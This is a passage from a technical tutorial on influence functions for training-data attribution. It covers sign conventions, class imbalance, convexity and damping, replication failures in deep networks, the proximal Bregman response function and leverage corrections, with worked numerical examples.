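Nahin and colleagues tested the sign by removing examples from both ends of the ranking, and it was correct. For each class in two image datasets and two text datasets, they removed the 10% of training examples scored as most helpful to that class and retrained the network, then did the same with the most harmful 10%. Accuracy on the target class fell when they removed the helpful examples and rose when they removed the harmful ones. Across all classes, including those they had not targeted, the rank correlation between the removed examples' total influence and the change in accuracy was above 0.8.

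A check that takes less computation is to deliberately mislabel a few training examples, refit the model once, and see where they rank. With a clean validation set, most should be near the harmful end. Ye and colleagues score rankings by the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example looks more harmful than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, so a result far below that suggests a reversed sign. On a set of photographs with many human labelling errors, the standard formula reached only about 66% with a neural network, so a few planted errors far from the harmful end don't imply that the sign is reversed.

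### Why clean data still contain harmful examples

Even with the correct sign and a dataset free of errors, some examples will almost always count as harmful. The reason is the zero sum used earlier as an arithmetic check, which holds if each example's loss includes its share of any penalty:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{I}_i = -\,g_V^\top H^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^n g_i = 0$$

The influence values sum to zero because giving every example the same extra weight only multiplies the training loss by a constant, which doesn't move its minimum. So unless all the values are zero, some must be positive and some negative. A positive value means the example pulls the parameters in a direction that raises the validation loss. In a fitted model the pulls from all the examples cancel, so correct examples pull in harmful directions too, and a positive value doesn't prove that an example is defective.

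The values add up to zero even if the analyst drops the minus sign or replaces $H^{-1}$ with any other matrix, so scores can pass the zero-sum check described earlier and still rank the examples backwards.

If the software applies the penalty separately, the sum can differ from zero, and the difference is informative. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ outside the examples' losses, their gradients average $-\lambda\hat\theta$ at the fitted parameters, and the average influence value becomes

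$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{I}_i = \lambda\, g_V^\top H^{-1}\hat\theta = -\lambda\,\frac{dV}{d\lambda}$$

Here $dV/d\lambda$ is the rate at which the validation loss changes as the penalty gets stronger. If a stronger penalty would lower the validation loss, the average training example looks harmful, and the analyst should adjust the penalty before deleting any data. If the analyst has tuned $\lambda$ to minimise the loss on the same validation set, the derivative is zero and the influence values sum to zero again.

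The sum does not determine how many examples have positive values. In the worked example, two of the eight patients did, but when values are spread evenly around zero, about half of the examples do. Haddad and Ghosh found such a case when training a neural network to rank documents for search queries. Their training labels came from an automatic ranking method, so they knew some were wrong. They treated the network's last layer as a logistic regression, computed each training example's total influence on a development set of 50 queries, and deleted every example whose removal was predicted to lower the loss. This typically removed around half of the training set.

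One of the most harmful examples was clearly mislabelled. For the query "pictures of easter mice", the label ranked a document about the computer device above one about pictures that recall the holiday. But Haddad and Ghosh don't report how much of the deleted half was mislabelled, and the zero-sum result suggests that a large fraction of examples could look harmful even if every label were correct.

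The model retrained on the remaining half gave better search results than the baseline network. NDCG@10, a measure of how well the top ten results are ordered, rose from 0.388 to 0.401. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deletion, because the baseline used a different loss function.

Ye and colleagues also observe that average influence tends towards zero in trained networks, and regard this as a weakness of the standard formula. They propose first adjusting the network to the validation set, then scoring each training example by $g_i^\top H_V^{-1} g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the example's loss and $H_V$ is the Hessian of the validation loss, both computed on the adjusted network. This score cannot be negative when the validation loss curves upwards in every direction, so its sign no longer separates helpful examples from harmful ones, though the score can still rank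 them.

### How the validation mix changes the sign

The sign of a training example's influence depends on the validation set. The eight-patient model predicts a positive label with probability 0.75 for every patient. If a share $q$ of the validation patients is positive, the validation gradient is $0.75-q$. The influence value is then $4(q-0.75)$ for a negative training patient and $-\tfrac{4}{3}(q-0.75)$ for a positive one.

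| Validation mix, positive to negative | Influence of a negative patient | Exact effect of deleting one | Influence of a positive patient | Exact effect of deleting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | +0.6 | −0.064 | −0.2 | +0.031 |
| 3:1 | 0 | +0.040 | 0 | +0.003 |
| 1:1 | −1.0 | +0.213 | +0.33 | −0.042 |

The training records are the same in every row. At 9:1 the validation set has a larger share of positive patients than the training set, so a higher predicted probability lowers the loss, and the negative patients look harmful. At 1:1 the positive patients look harmful instead. At 3:1 the two sets have the same mix and every influence value is zero, but the exact effect of deleting any patient is still a higher loss, so a zero influence value doesn't mean that an example is safe to delete.

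Deleting several top-ranked examples is dangerous when they belong to a minority class. At a 9:1 class ratio, the two negative patients rank highest, and deleting one of them lowers the validation loss. But if the analyst deletes both, only positive patients remain. The model then predicts positive with probability 1, and its loss on the negative validation patients is infinite.

Minority examples also tend to have influence scores of larger magnitude, because the model fits them worse. A negative patient's influence is three times the size of a positive one's, whatever the class mix of the validation set. When the sign marks the smaller class as harmful, a fixed cut-off selects a disproportionate number of its members.

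Analysts can create the mismatch themselves by discarding majority examples until the two training classes are equal while leaving the validation set at its natural mix. The minority class then makes up a larger share of the training set than of the validation set, and its examples tend to look harmful whether or not their labels are correct. Valeriano and colleagues balance the classes inside each cross-validation loop, but they also remove examples in proportion to the size of each class. This stops the filter from making any imbalance worse, though it doesn't protect rare cases within a class.

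### Scoring each class separately

The average validation loss can hide opposite effects on different classes. In the worked example, a negative patient has an influence of +1.0 on the loss of positive validation patients and −3.0 on the loss of negative ones. Weighting these 9:1, 3:1 and 1:1 gives the +0.6, 0 and −1.0 in the table. Choosing a validation mix therefore means deciding how much each class's errors should count, and an analyst who keeps the two numbers separate can see the trade-off before choosing.

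Nahin and colleagues propose doing this for every training example. Each entry of their influence vector is the example's total influence on the validation examples of one class. With a direct or iterative solver, this takes one linear solve per class instead of a single solve. An example that harms every class is a much better candidate for deletion than one that helps some classes and harms others. None of the eight patients harms both classes, since a positive patient has an influence of −0.33 on positive validation patients and +1.0 on negative ones. A filter that required harm to every class would therefore leave all eight in the training set.

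They tested the idea with logistic regression on artificial data. One dataset had two classes of 300 points that a straight line could separate, and they flipped the labels of 50 points in one class and 20 in the other. The mislabelled points scored as harmful to both classes, while most of the clean points helped one class and hurt the other. A second dataset had 350 points per class and no wrong labels, but no straight line could separate the classes. Its influence vectors fell roughly along a line on which helping one class meant hurting the other. Points near the boundary and points that a linear model was bound to misclassify had the largest values. A filter based on overall harm could have deleted many of these correctly labelled points.

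A few wrong labels in well-separated data are an easy case. A correctly labelled but unusual example can also harm every class, so class-by-class scores narrow down which examples to inspect but don't prove that they are faulty. The score for a rare class is the least reliable because it depends on only a few validation examples.

Changing the weights of several training examples at once may improve accuracy on every class, even if no single example harms them all. Nahin and colleagues choose these weights during training with linear programming, a method for optimising a weighted sum under constraints. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they repeated one pass through the training data that had lowered accuracy on three classes. With the new weights, accuracy on those classes was 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points higher than after the ordinary pass, and no other class lost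 more than 1.2 points. They report much larger gains elsewhere, including a rise from 69.9% to 81.1% for one class, but that figure compares the model with its state one pass earlier, so ordinary training may account for part of the rise.

### Four children among 20,000 patients

A filter can also damage groups that are not classes. In Koh and Liang's hospital case, the affected group was children under ten. The records of the four who remained in the training data stood out because their influence was so large. Many other patients' records presumably also had a harmful sign, but their influence was far smaller.

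The case is easy to misread because Koh and Liang report the negative of their formula's value. They describe the three readmitted children as having very negative influence and the fourth as having very positive influence. A reader who applied the printed formula's sign convention to these descriptions would wrongly conclude that the fourth child's record was the harmful one, when it was the only one of the four that helped.

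The signs also depend on which child the model is predicting. If two validation patients have the same features but opposite labels, their prediction errors have opposite signs, and each training record's influence also has opposite signs for the two patients. The three readmitted children's records were harmful for a child who did not return to hospital, but they would be helpful, and the fourth record harmful, for an otherwise identical child who did return.

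Deleting the three harmful records might correct the prediction for the misclassified child, but it would leave only one child in the training data, and that child did not return to hospital. The errors appeared after Koh and Liang deleted the records of 20 other children, so the right fix is to restore those records.

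## Why the loss should be smooth and convex

Penalised logistic regression, the model in Koh and Liang's digit test, meets all three conditions the derivation relies on. The fitted parameters lie at a minimum of the training loss, the loss can be differentiated twice, and the Hessian is positive definite, so the loss curves upwards in every direction. Many other models violate at least one of these conditions, but the formula usually still returns a number.

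### Where the derivation uses each condition

The Taylor expansion lost its first term because the gradient of the training loss is zero at a minimum. If training stops early at parameters $\tilde\theta$, that gradient is not zero, and the predicted change in the parameters becomes

$$\Delta \approx -H^{-1}\nabla R(\tilde\theta) \;-\; \epsilon H^{-1} g_i$$

Koh and Liang derive this in an appendix. The term $-H^{-1}\nabla R(\tilde\theta)$ is the change in the parameters that would come from finishing training, and it is the same for every example. Only the term with $\epsilon$ depends on the example, so a ranking of examples can still hold when training stops early. However, comparing the unfinished model with a fully trained refit is misleading, because the difference between them also includes the first term.

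For example, suppose that training the eight-patient model stops at a bias of 0.5 instead of 1.10, so the model predicts 0.62 and its loss on the positive validation patient is 0.474. If the analyst then deletes a positive patient and trains to the minimum, the loss falls to 0.336, and the deletion seems to have helped. But finishing the training with all eight patients would have reduced the loss to 0.288, so the deletion raised it by 0.049. The influence formula, applied at the unfinished parameters, predicts a rise of 0.076, which is too large but has the right sign.

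The expansion also replaces the gradient with its tangent, whose slope is the Hessian, so the loss needs a second derivative. With absolute error, each training example's loss has a slope of −1 or +1 and a second derivative of zero, except at the kink, where neither derivative exists. The formula can't invert a Hessian of zero, even though removing an example can change the fit. For example, deleting the 9 from the labels 1, 2 and 9 moves the median, which minimises absolute error, from 2 to 1.5. Decision trees don't even have an informative gradient, because a small change in the threshold of a split usually changes no predictions.

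The last step solves $H\Delta=-\epsilon g_i$, which for a single parameter means dividing by the curvature. A curvature of 0.01 instead of 0.1 makes the predicted movement ten times as large, so nearly flat directions, and any errors in them, can dominate the scores. If the curvature is negative, the division reverses the direction of movement. The formula solves for the nearest point where the slope is zero, which is a maximum in a direction that curves downwards.

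Zero curvature is sometimes harmless. Suppose a dataset has one indicator column for each hospital ward, and every patient is in exactly one ward. Adding 1 to the bias and subtracting 1 from every ward's weight then changes no prediction. An unpenalised logistic regression therefore has a line of minima, so its Hessian has no inverse, but they all give the same predictions. Dropping one ward's column removes the redundancy.

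With the direct method, the software can check this condition while it solves the system. Cholesky factorisation, the standard way to solve a system with a positive definite matrix, stops with an error if the matrix is not positive definite. A general-purpose solver does not report an error when some of the curvatures are negative.

### A convex loss without a minimum

A convex loss may have no minimum. If we delete both negative patients from the eight-patient training set, the six remaining patients are all positive, so raising the bias always lowers the training loss. The bias then has no best value, and there is no refitted model for the formula to approximate. The formula still gives an estimate. It adds the two deleted patients' estimated effects of −0.125 each to get −0.25, which would mean that the loss on the positive validation patient falls from 0.288 to 0.038.

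The estimate of −0.25 looks reasonable only because the validation patient is positive. As the bias rises, the loss on that patient approaches zero, so the true change approaches −0.288. For a negative validation patient, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.75, but the actual loss grows without limit. In practice, an optimiser stops at a finite bias, so the measured effect of removal depends on its stopping rule.

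The same thing happens whenever some combination of the features perfectly separates the two labels in the training data. Doubling all the weights then makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, however large the weights already are. A single feature can cause this. In the hospital case, if an analyst deleted the fourth child's record, every remaining child would have been readmitted, and without a penalty the weight on the child indicator would grow without limit.

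Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the curvature of logistic regression's loss also shrinks exponentially as the weights grow, so no positive lower bound on it holds everywhere. Earlier error guarantees assumed such a bound. They replace it with a local condition on the Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss on the remaining examples. The curvature must be at least $c$ within some distance $r$ of the point where the step lands, and the change in curvature along the step, multiplied by the step's length, must be at most $h$. If $h/c$ is less than $r$, the loss has a minimum within $h/c$ of the landing point.

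We apply this one-parameter version to the eight patients, using the total loss instead of the average. After deleting one negative patient, the Newton step moves the bias from 1.10 to 1.67, and $h$ is 0.217. Within a distance of 0.3 the curvature is at least 0.75, so $h/c$ is 0.29 and the condition holds. The refitted bias is 1.79, only 0.12 from where the Newton step ended. After deleting both negative patients, $h$ is 0.91 and the curvature falls too quickly for any distance to satisfy the condition.

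### Restoring the minimum with a penalty

L2 regularisation adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the average training loss. This adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so a convex loss becomes strictly convex. It also penalises very large parameters, so the loss has a minimum at finite parameter values even when the labels are separable.

Suppose the eight-patient model has a penalty on its bias with $\lambda=0.01$, and each patient's loss includes an equal share of the penalty. Deleting both negative patients then moves the bias from 1.04 to 3.36 instead of to infinity.

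| Validation patient | Loss before | Loss after deleting both | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.302 | 0.034 | −0.268 | −0.241 |
| Negative | 1.345 | 3.394 | +2.05 | +0.68 |

The penalty makes the removal effect well defined, but the formula still predicts only a third of the damage to the prediction for the negative patient. The formula is a linear approximation, and deleting a quarter of the training set, including all of one class, is too large a change for it to be accurate.

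Many software packages penalise the weights but not the bias. A unique minimum still exists as long as both labels remain in the training data. If only one label remains, the bias diverges to infinity, however strongly the weights are penalised.

A tiny penalty is enough for a unique minimum, but it gives only weak guarantees. The earlier bounds that Rubinstein and Hopkins review grow with $1/\lambda^3$, so a penalty ten times smaller makes the bound a thousand times looser. The penalty that minimises test loss also tends to shrink as the dataset grows. They find that in a typical case these bounds get worse with more data, even though the estimates get better. Their local condition avoids this problem because it uses the curvature that comes from the data near the solution.

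### Damping

Damping also adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian, but only when the analyst computes the scores, not during training. Bae and colleagues show that the damped scores approximate a refit with an extra penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$, on moving away from the current parameters. This penalty keeps the parameters near their current values, whereas ordinary regularisation pulls them towards zero.

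Damping by $\lambda$ multiplies the predicted movement in a direction with curvature $h$ by $h/(h+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.01$, a direction with curvature 1 keeps 99% of its movement, but one with curvature 0.001 keeps only 9%. This stabilises the scores by suppressing the directions in which the data constrain the parameters least.

Too much damping can reverse the sign of a score. In the earlier example with two pixels, the training image was harmful because the first entry of $H^{-1}x_i$ was −8.3. Damping of 0.01 shrinks this entry to −4.4, damping of 0.06 makes it zero, and larger values make the harmful image look helpful. An analyst who needs damping should try several values and check which examples' scores keep their sign.

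### Two early tests outside the conditions

Koh and Liang tried the formula on two models that don't meet its conditions, and their results encouraged people to use it far more widely.

The first model was a linear support vector machine that separated handwritten 1s from 7s. It minimises the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-s)$, where $s$ is the model's score for the correct label, which is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the model is more confident. The loss is convex, but it has a kink at $s=1$ and is straight on both sides. Setting the derivatives at the kink to zero left the penalty as the only source of curvature. The formula greatly overestimated the effects of deletion, because the Hessian contained no information about how close each example was to the kink.

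Koh and Liang then kept the trained weights and replaced the hinge with a smooth curve for the scoring step only:

$$t\,\log\!\left(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\right)$$

As $t$ approaches zero, the smoothed loss approaches the hinge. With $t=0.001$, its curvature is 250 at the kink but only about 0.05 at a distance of 0.01, so the curvature shows which examples are close to crossing the kink. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* tested the method on a misclassified image by deleting each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and retraining with the original hinge. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss was 0.95 with $t=0.001$ and 0.91 with $t=0.1$. Smoothing therefore seems to be enough to handle a kink in an otherwise convex loss, at least for large effects in a linear model.

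The second model was a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the digit images. It had not converged after 500,000 iterations, and another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so Koh and Liang added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. However, they started each refit from the trained parameters instead of from scratch and ran it for 30,000 steps, which keeps the new model close to the old one.

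### Why neural networks are different

The loss of a neural network with a hidden layer almost always has several minima. If two hidden units swap all their weights, the network computes the same function, so every minimum has a counterpart with the same loss. Halfway between the two, both units have the same weights, so the network has in effect lost one of them. This usually raises the loss, which could not happen between two equally good minima if the loss were convex.

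Training also tends to stop at a point that is not a minimum. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the parameters of modern networks are usually neither optimal nor stationary, and the Hessian is usually singular or has negative curvature in some directions, which leaves the original formula undefined. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that when the Hessian is singular, the parameters' response to a change in an example's weight is not unique.

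When several sets of weights minimise the loss, the result of deleting an example depends on where retraining starts. Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained with squared error on two examples, with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and a target of 1 for both. Starting from zero, gradient descent fits both examples exactly with weights of $(1,1)$. If the second example is then deleted, retraining from the fitted weights (a warm start) changes nothing, because the model already fits the remaining example. Retraining from zero (a cold start) ends at $(1,0)$, because the remaining example doesn't affect the second weight. For a validation example identical to the deleted one, the removal effect is 0 with a warm start and 1 with a cold start. The influence formula gives 0, because the deleted example had no prediction error.

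This problem arises in practice for large networks because they often fit their training data almost exactly. In a model whose loss is strictly convex and has a minimum, training reaches the same minimum from a warm start as from a cold one.

### Failed replications

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the formula on networks of increasing size. They began with a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. When they trained it with weight decay, the usual name for an L2 penalty in neural networks, the rank correlation between estimated influence and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular. Adding damping of 0.001 after training gave a correlation of only 0.51, so damping was a poor substitute for a penalty during training.

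In further tests on the same data, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. The largest curvature rose with depth, which suggests that the tangent became a poor approximation. Networks with smooth activation functions showed the same pattern as networks with kinks, so kinks were probably not the main cause of the decline.

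They then tested standard image networks. For each network, they picked the test image with the highest loss, found the 40 training images with the most influence on it, and retrained with each of those images removed, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with the networks listed roughly from simplest to deepest.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
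|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The small CNN, which has the same design as Koh and Liang's network, reproduced their result when trained with weight decay. The deeper networks did not reproduce it on MNIST. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 deletions, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 may be due to chance. Weight decay did not always help, since three of the networks did better without it on CIFAR-10.

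The result for the small CNN also depended on which examples Basu and colleagues checked. The correlation was high for the 100 most influential training images, although it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. It dropped sharply for images around the 30th percentile of the influence scores, so a high correlation at the top of a ranking is little evidence of a high correlation further down.

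On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. The retraining itself was unreliable. Training the original network for two more epochs (passes through the data) without deleting anything lowered the loss on one test image by 0.68 and raised it on the other by 0.07. The effect of one image in 1.2 million is unlikely to be distinguishable from changes of that size. A low correlation could mean that the scores were wrong, the retraining results were mostly noise, or both.

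Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, followed up this doubt by first checking the formula in a setting where convexity holds and then examining the procedures that researchers use to validate it. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, summarise the 2023 paper as concluding that unstable validation procedures may be to blame, rather than non-convexity or a lack of regularisation. That would weaken the case against the scores, but it would not show that they predict the effect of retraining.

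### A different question from retraining

Bae and colleagues accept that the scores disagree with retraining and explain why. Of the five sources of discrepancy that they separate, three are differences in what is being estimated:

- Retraining usually starts from scratch, but the formula describes changes near the current parameters.
- Damping adds a penalty on moving away from those parameters.
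- Retraining may continue an unfinished fit, which changes the model even if nothing is deleted.

The other two are calculation errors, which come from using a linear approximation and from solving the linear system approximately. For every kind of neural network tested, the first three together were larger than the calculation errors. In a small language model trained for ten epochs, unfinished training contributed the most.

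They then define a target that the scores do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Starting from the trained parameters $\theta^s$, it is the solution of

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n D_j(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}L(z_i,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

The Bregman divergence $D_j$ measures how far the prediction for training example $j$ has moved from the trained model's prediction. For squared error, it is the squared difference between the two. The sum therefore penalises changes to the model's predictions, including the wrong ones. The middle term pushes up the loss on the example under study, and the last term is the damping penalty. The PBRF is the model that raises the loss on that one example while changing as little else as possible. For an unpenalised logistic regression at its minimum, with no damping, this is the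 same model as retraining without the example would give, so the distinction matters only when one of these conditions fails.

The Gauss–Newton matrix can replace the Hessian when calculating influence scores. It keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and leaves out the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. For the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues, so a little damping makes it invertible. In logistic regression the outputs are linear in the parameters, so the two matrices are identical.

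They compared the scores with three alternatives on MNIST, deleting random training images instead of the most influential ones. These are the rank correlations for the change in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
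| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Their general procedure used 20 deletions per model, too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but the gap between the first and last columns is far too large to be due to chance. The scores track the PBRF but are almost no help in predicting the result of retraining from scratch.

How useful this is depends on what the analyst wants. Bae and colleagues argue that the effect of extra training is a nuisance, and the early-stopped eight-patient model supports them. They also say that the PBRF can be used to identify influential or mislabelled examples without matching retraining. But someone who deletes examples to improve a model will normally train a new one from scratch, so they need to account for the difference between a warm and a cold start. Even if a score correctly predicts the PBRF, deleting the examples it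 identifies as harmful can leave the new model no better.

The two groups also disagree about the size of that difference. Basu and colleagues retrained some models both ways and got similar correlations, while Bae and colleagues found that the starting point was one of the main sources of discrepancy. Bae and colleagues also didn't find a strong relationship with depth. The two groups tested different networks and chose the deleted examples differently, so neither result refutes the other.

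The PBRF has since become a standard way to justify influence scores in large networks. Both *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* and *Steering by Influence* use it with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the formula's unrealistic assumptions.

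### Which assumptions can be repaired

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examine each assumption in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* and conclude that a lack of convexity is not the main obstacle. If the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point, a small change in the weights of the training examples produces a new stationary point nearby, and the usual formula gives its direction. This holds even if some curvatures are negative. If the Hessian is singular, the formula can still be applied by holding the parameters fixed in the flat directions and using it for the others.

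The numerical problems can be severe, though. In their image network, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation was around 0.0001. Making the Hessian positive definite would take damping about 50,000 times larger than the regularisation. Conjugate gradients is designed to find the minimum of a quadratic, but a quadratic with negative curvature has no minimum, so the scores it gave in their experiments had no predictive power. They switched to conjugate residuals, a related solver that does not need a positive definite matrix.

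The harder problem is that retraining may not lead to the nearby stationary point at all. Schioppa and colleagues prove that the distance between two training runs, one with a slightly altered loss, is at most

$$C\epsilon S\left(1+e^{2AS}\right)$$

where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps, and $C$ and $A$ are constants that depend on the loss. The influence formula needs this distance to stay roughly proportional to $\epsilon$. An upper bound doesn't prove that the runs separate this fast, so they measured it. They gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training BERT, a language model, and a ResNet image network. In both, the distance grew exponentially with $S$. For BERT the growth rate was between 30 and 130, so each additional 0.01 of summed learning rate multiplied the distance by between 1.3 and 3.7.

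They also tracked how well the scores predicted changes in test loss as retraining went on, for 32 training and 16 test examples at a time. They kept the order of the data the same in every run, which removes the most obvious source of noise. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high and declined steadily. This would not happen with a convex loss whose curvature has a positive lower bound, because gradient descent with suitable steps takes both runs to their own minima, which lie close together.

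Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores for deep networks can predict the effects of only a limited amount of further training. This fits the positive results for small networks in two studies (Koh and Liang; Basu and colleagues), which both retrained briefly from the trained parameters. A short fine-tuning run is therefore a fairer test of the scores than a full refit, but the scores don't reliably predict the effect of deleting data and retraining from scratch.

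### Newer scores for neural networks

To get more useful rankings from networks, a later method by Ye and colleagues adjusts the network to the validation set before scoring. They attribute the error to the last step of the derivation instead of the Hessian. That step uses the chain rule to approximate the validation loss with a straight line. If the loss curves sharply, the approximation is wrong after a short distance, even with a perfect estimate of how the parameters move. They therefore look for parameters where the validation loss is both low and flat.

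At such a point the validation gradient is close to zero, so the usual formula, which multiplies by that gradient, gives estimates close to zero. Ye and colleagues use the curvature of the validation loss instead. In their test on photographs with labelling errors, the standard formula at the adjusted parameters ranked a mislabelled example as more suspect than a clean one only 41.5% of the time, worse than chance. Replacing only its estimate of the loss change with the curvature-based one raised this to 95.9%, and also using the validation Hessian to estimate the parameter change raised it to 96.5%.

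Nearly all of the gain therefore came from a term that measures the size of an example's pull and ignores its direction. Such a term can expose wrong labels, because a network adjusted to clean data fits them badly. But the main experiments test how well the method detects and corrects labels and matches related examples. They don't measure the effect of leaving one example out, so they give no evidence of better agreement with retraining. The scores also depend heavily on the training run. The standard formula reached 66% at the end of training but 79% at epoch 60, which Ye and colleagues had picked because it worked best.

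Yang and colleagues go in the other direction and drop the Hessian altogether. Very heavy damping makes $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, so they use the identity from the start. With positive still meaning harmful, the score is

$$-\,g_V^\top g_i$$

The score is positive when a step that lowers the loss on the training example would raise the validation loss. Computing it needs no linear solve and cannot fail because of negative curvature. On three image datasets, this method was more than 100 times faster than most of the Hessian-based methods tested.

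The Hessian-free scores were tested on two artificial datasets with some flipped labels. For a logistic regression with 150 training points, ten of them mislabelled, the scores matched ordinary influence values almost perfectly. For a small neural network with 200 points, 20 of them mislabelled, the influence values of flipped and clean points overlapped, while the Hessian-free scores separated the two groups clearly. Neither test compared the scores with leave-one-out retraining. In other experiments, networks were retrained after flagged examples were removed in bulk, but higher accuracy after such a removal does not show that the individual scores were right.

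Yang and colleagues say that the score may not recover the exact influence value but reliably indicates whether an example is helpful or harmful. They also warn that it can fail when the network is poorly trained, because the validation gradient may then point in an uninformative direction. The claim about the sign is too strong even for a convex model. In Koh and Liang's test with 1s and 7s, leaving out the inverse Hessian gave many harmful images the wrong sign. The artificial data were probably easier because flipped labels produce large errors and there were only two features, so correlations between features were unlikely to reverse a sign. Leaving out the Hessian also saves almost no computation for a logistic regression small enough to solve directly.

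## Why there should be few parameters for the number of examples

An influence value can be wrong even if the loss is smooth and convex and the solver is exact. The error depends mainly on how many parameters the model has per training example. With 37 features and 24,000 patients, the error is usually negligible, but with more parameters than examples, the formula can miss most of the effect of deleting an example.

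Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex, twice-differentiable training loss but set no limit on the number of parameters, although Valeriano and colleagues attribute to them an assumption that the model has relatively few. Koh and Liang treat a large number of parameters only as a computing problem, which they address with iterative solvers. These solvers approximate the same influence values, so they can't correct an error in the formula itself. One such error grows with the number of parameters, so Valeriano and colleagues' condition is still sensible.

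### The deleted example stays in the Hessian

The Hessian in the influence formula covers every training example, including the one being removed. Removing that example reduces the curvature of the training loss, so the parameters move further than the formula predicts.

When the constant-prediction model is fitted with squared error to the training labels 1, 2 and 9, its fitted value is their mean, 4. The influence formula predicts that deleting the 9 will change this value by $(4-9)/3=-1.67$. The mean of the other two labels is 1.5, so the actual change is −2.5. The prediction is a third too small because the formula still includes the deleted example's third of the curvature. Dividing −1.67 by $1-\tfrac13$ corrects for this and gives −2.5.

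The same correction works for logistic regression, up to a smaller error. Let $A=nH$ be the Hessian of the summed loss, and let $w_i=p_i(1-p_i)$, so that example $i$ contributes $w_i x_i x_i^\top$ to $A$. A Newton step on the remaining examples moves the parameters by the $\Delta$ that solves

$$\left(A - w_i x_i x_i^\top\right)\Delta = g_i$$

The influence estimate of the movement is $A^{-1}g_i$. Substituting it for $\Delta$, and using the fact that $g_i$ is a multiple of $x_i$, gives

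$$\left(A - w_i x_i x_i^\top\right)A^{-1}g_i = (1-h_i)\,g_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}\;x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

The right-hand side should have been $g_i$, so the influence estimate is too small by the factor $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and is the share of the curvature that comes from the example itself, measured in the direction that deleting the example moves the parameters. A leverage of 0.01 makes the estimate 1% smaller than the Newton step, and a leverage of 0.5 makes it 50% smaller.

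Dividing by this factor gives a corrected estimate of the removal effect:

$$V(\hat\theta_{-i}) - V(\hat\theta) \approx -\frac{\mathcal{I}_i}{n(1-h_i)}$$

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins) recommends routinely replacing the ordinary score with this rescaled one. The factor is exact for the Newton step if the software adds a fixed penalty to the sum of the losses. If the penalty is instead divided among the examples, deleting an example also removes its share, and the factor is slightly inaccurate.

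For least squares, the Newton step is exact because the curvature doesn't change as the parameters move. That is why Cook could calculate the effects of deletions from a single fit. In logistic regression the curvature does change, so some error remains after the correction.

All eight patients have the same leverage because the model has no features to tell them apart. With $p=0.75$, each patient contributes 0.1875 to a total curvature of 1.5, or one eighth. The correction therefore divides every estimate by 0.875.

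| | Deleting a negative patient | Deleting a positive patient |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the bias, influence | +0.500 | −0.167 |
| Movement of the bias, corrected | +0.571 | −0.190 |
| Movement of the bias, exact | +0.693 | −0.182 |
| Removal effect, influence | −0.125 | +0.042 |
| Removal effect, corrected | −0.143 | +0.048 |
| Removal effect, exact | −0.134 | +0.049 |

The correction brings three of the four estimates closer to the exact answer. The exception is the effect of removing a negative patient. In that case, the plain formula's two errors had offset each other, and the correction reduces only one of them.

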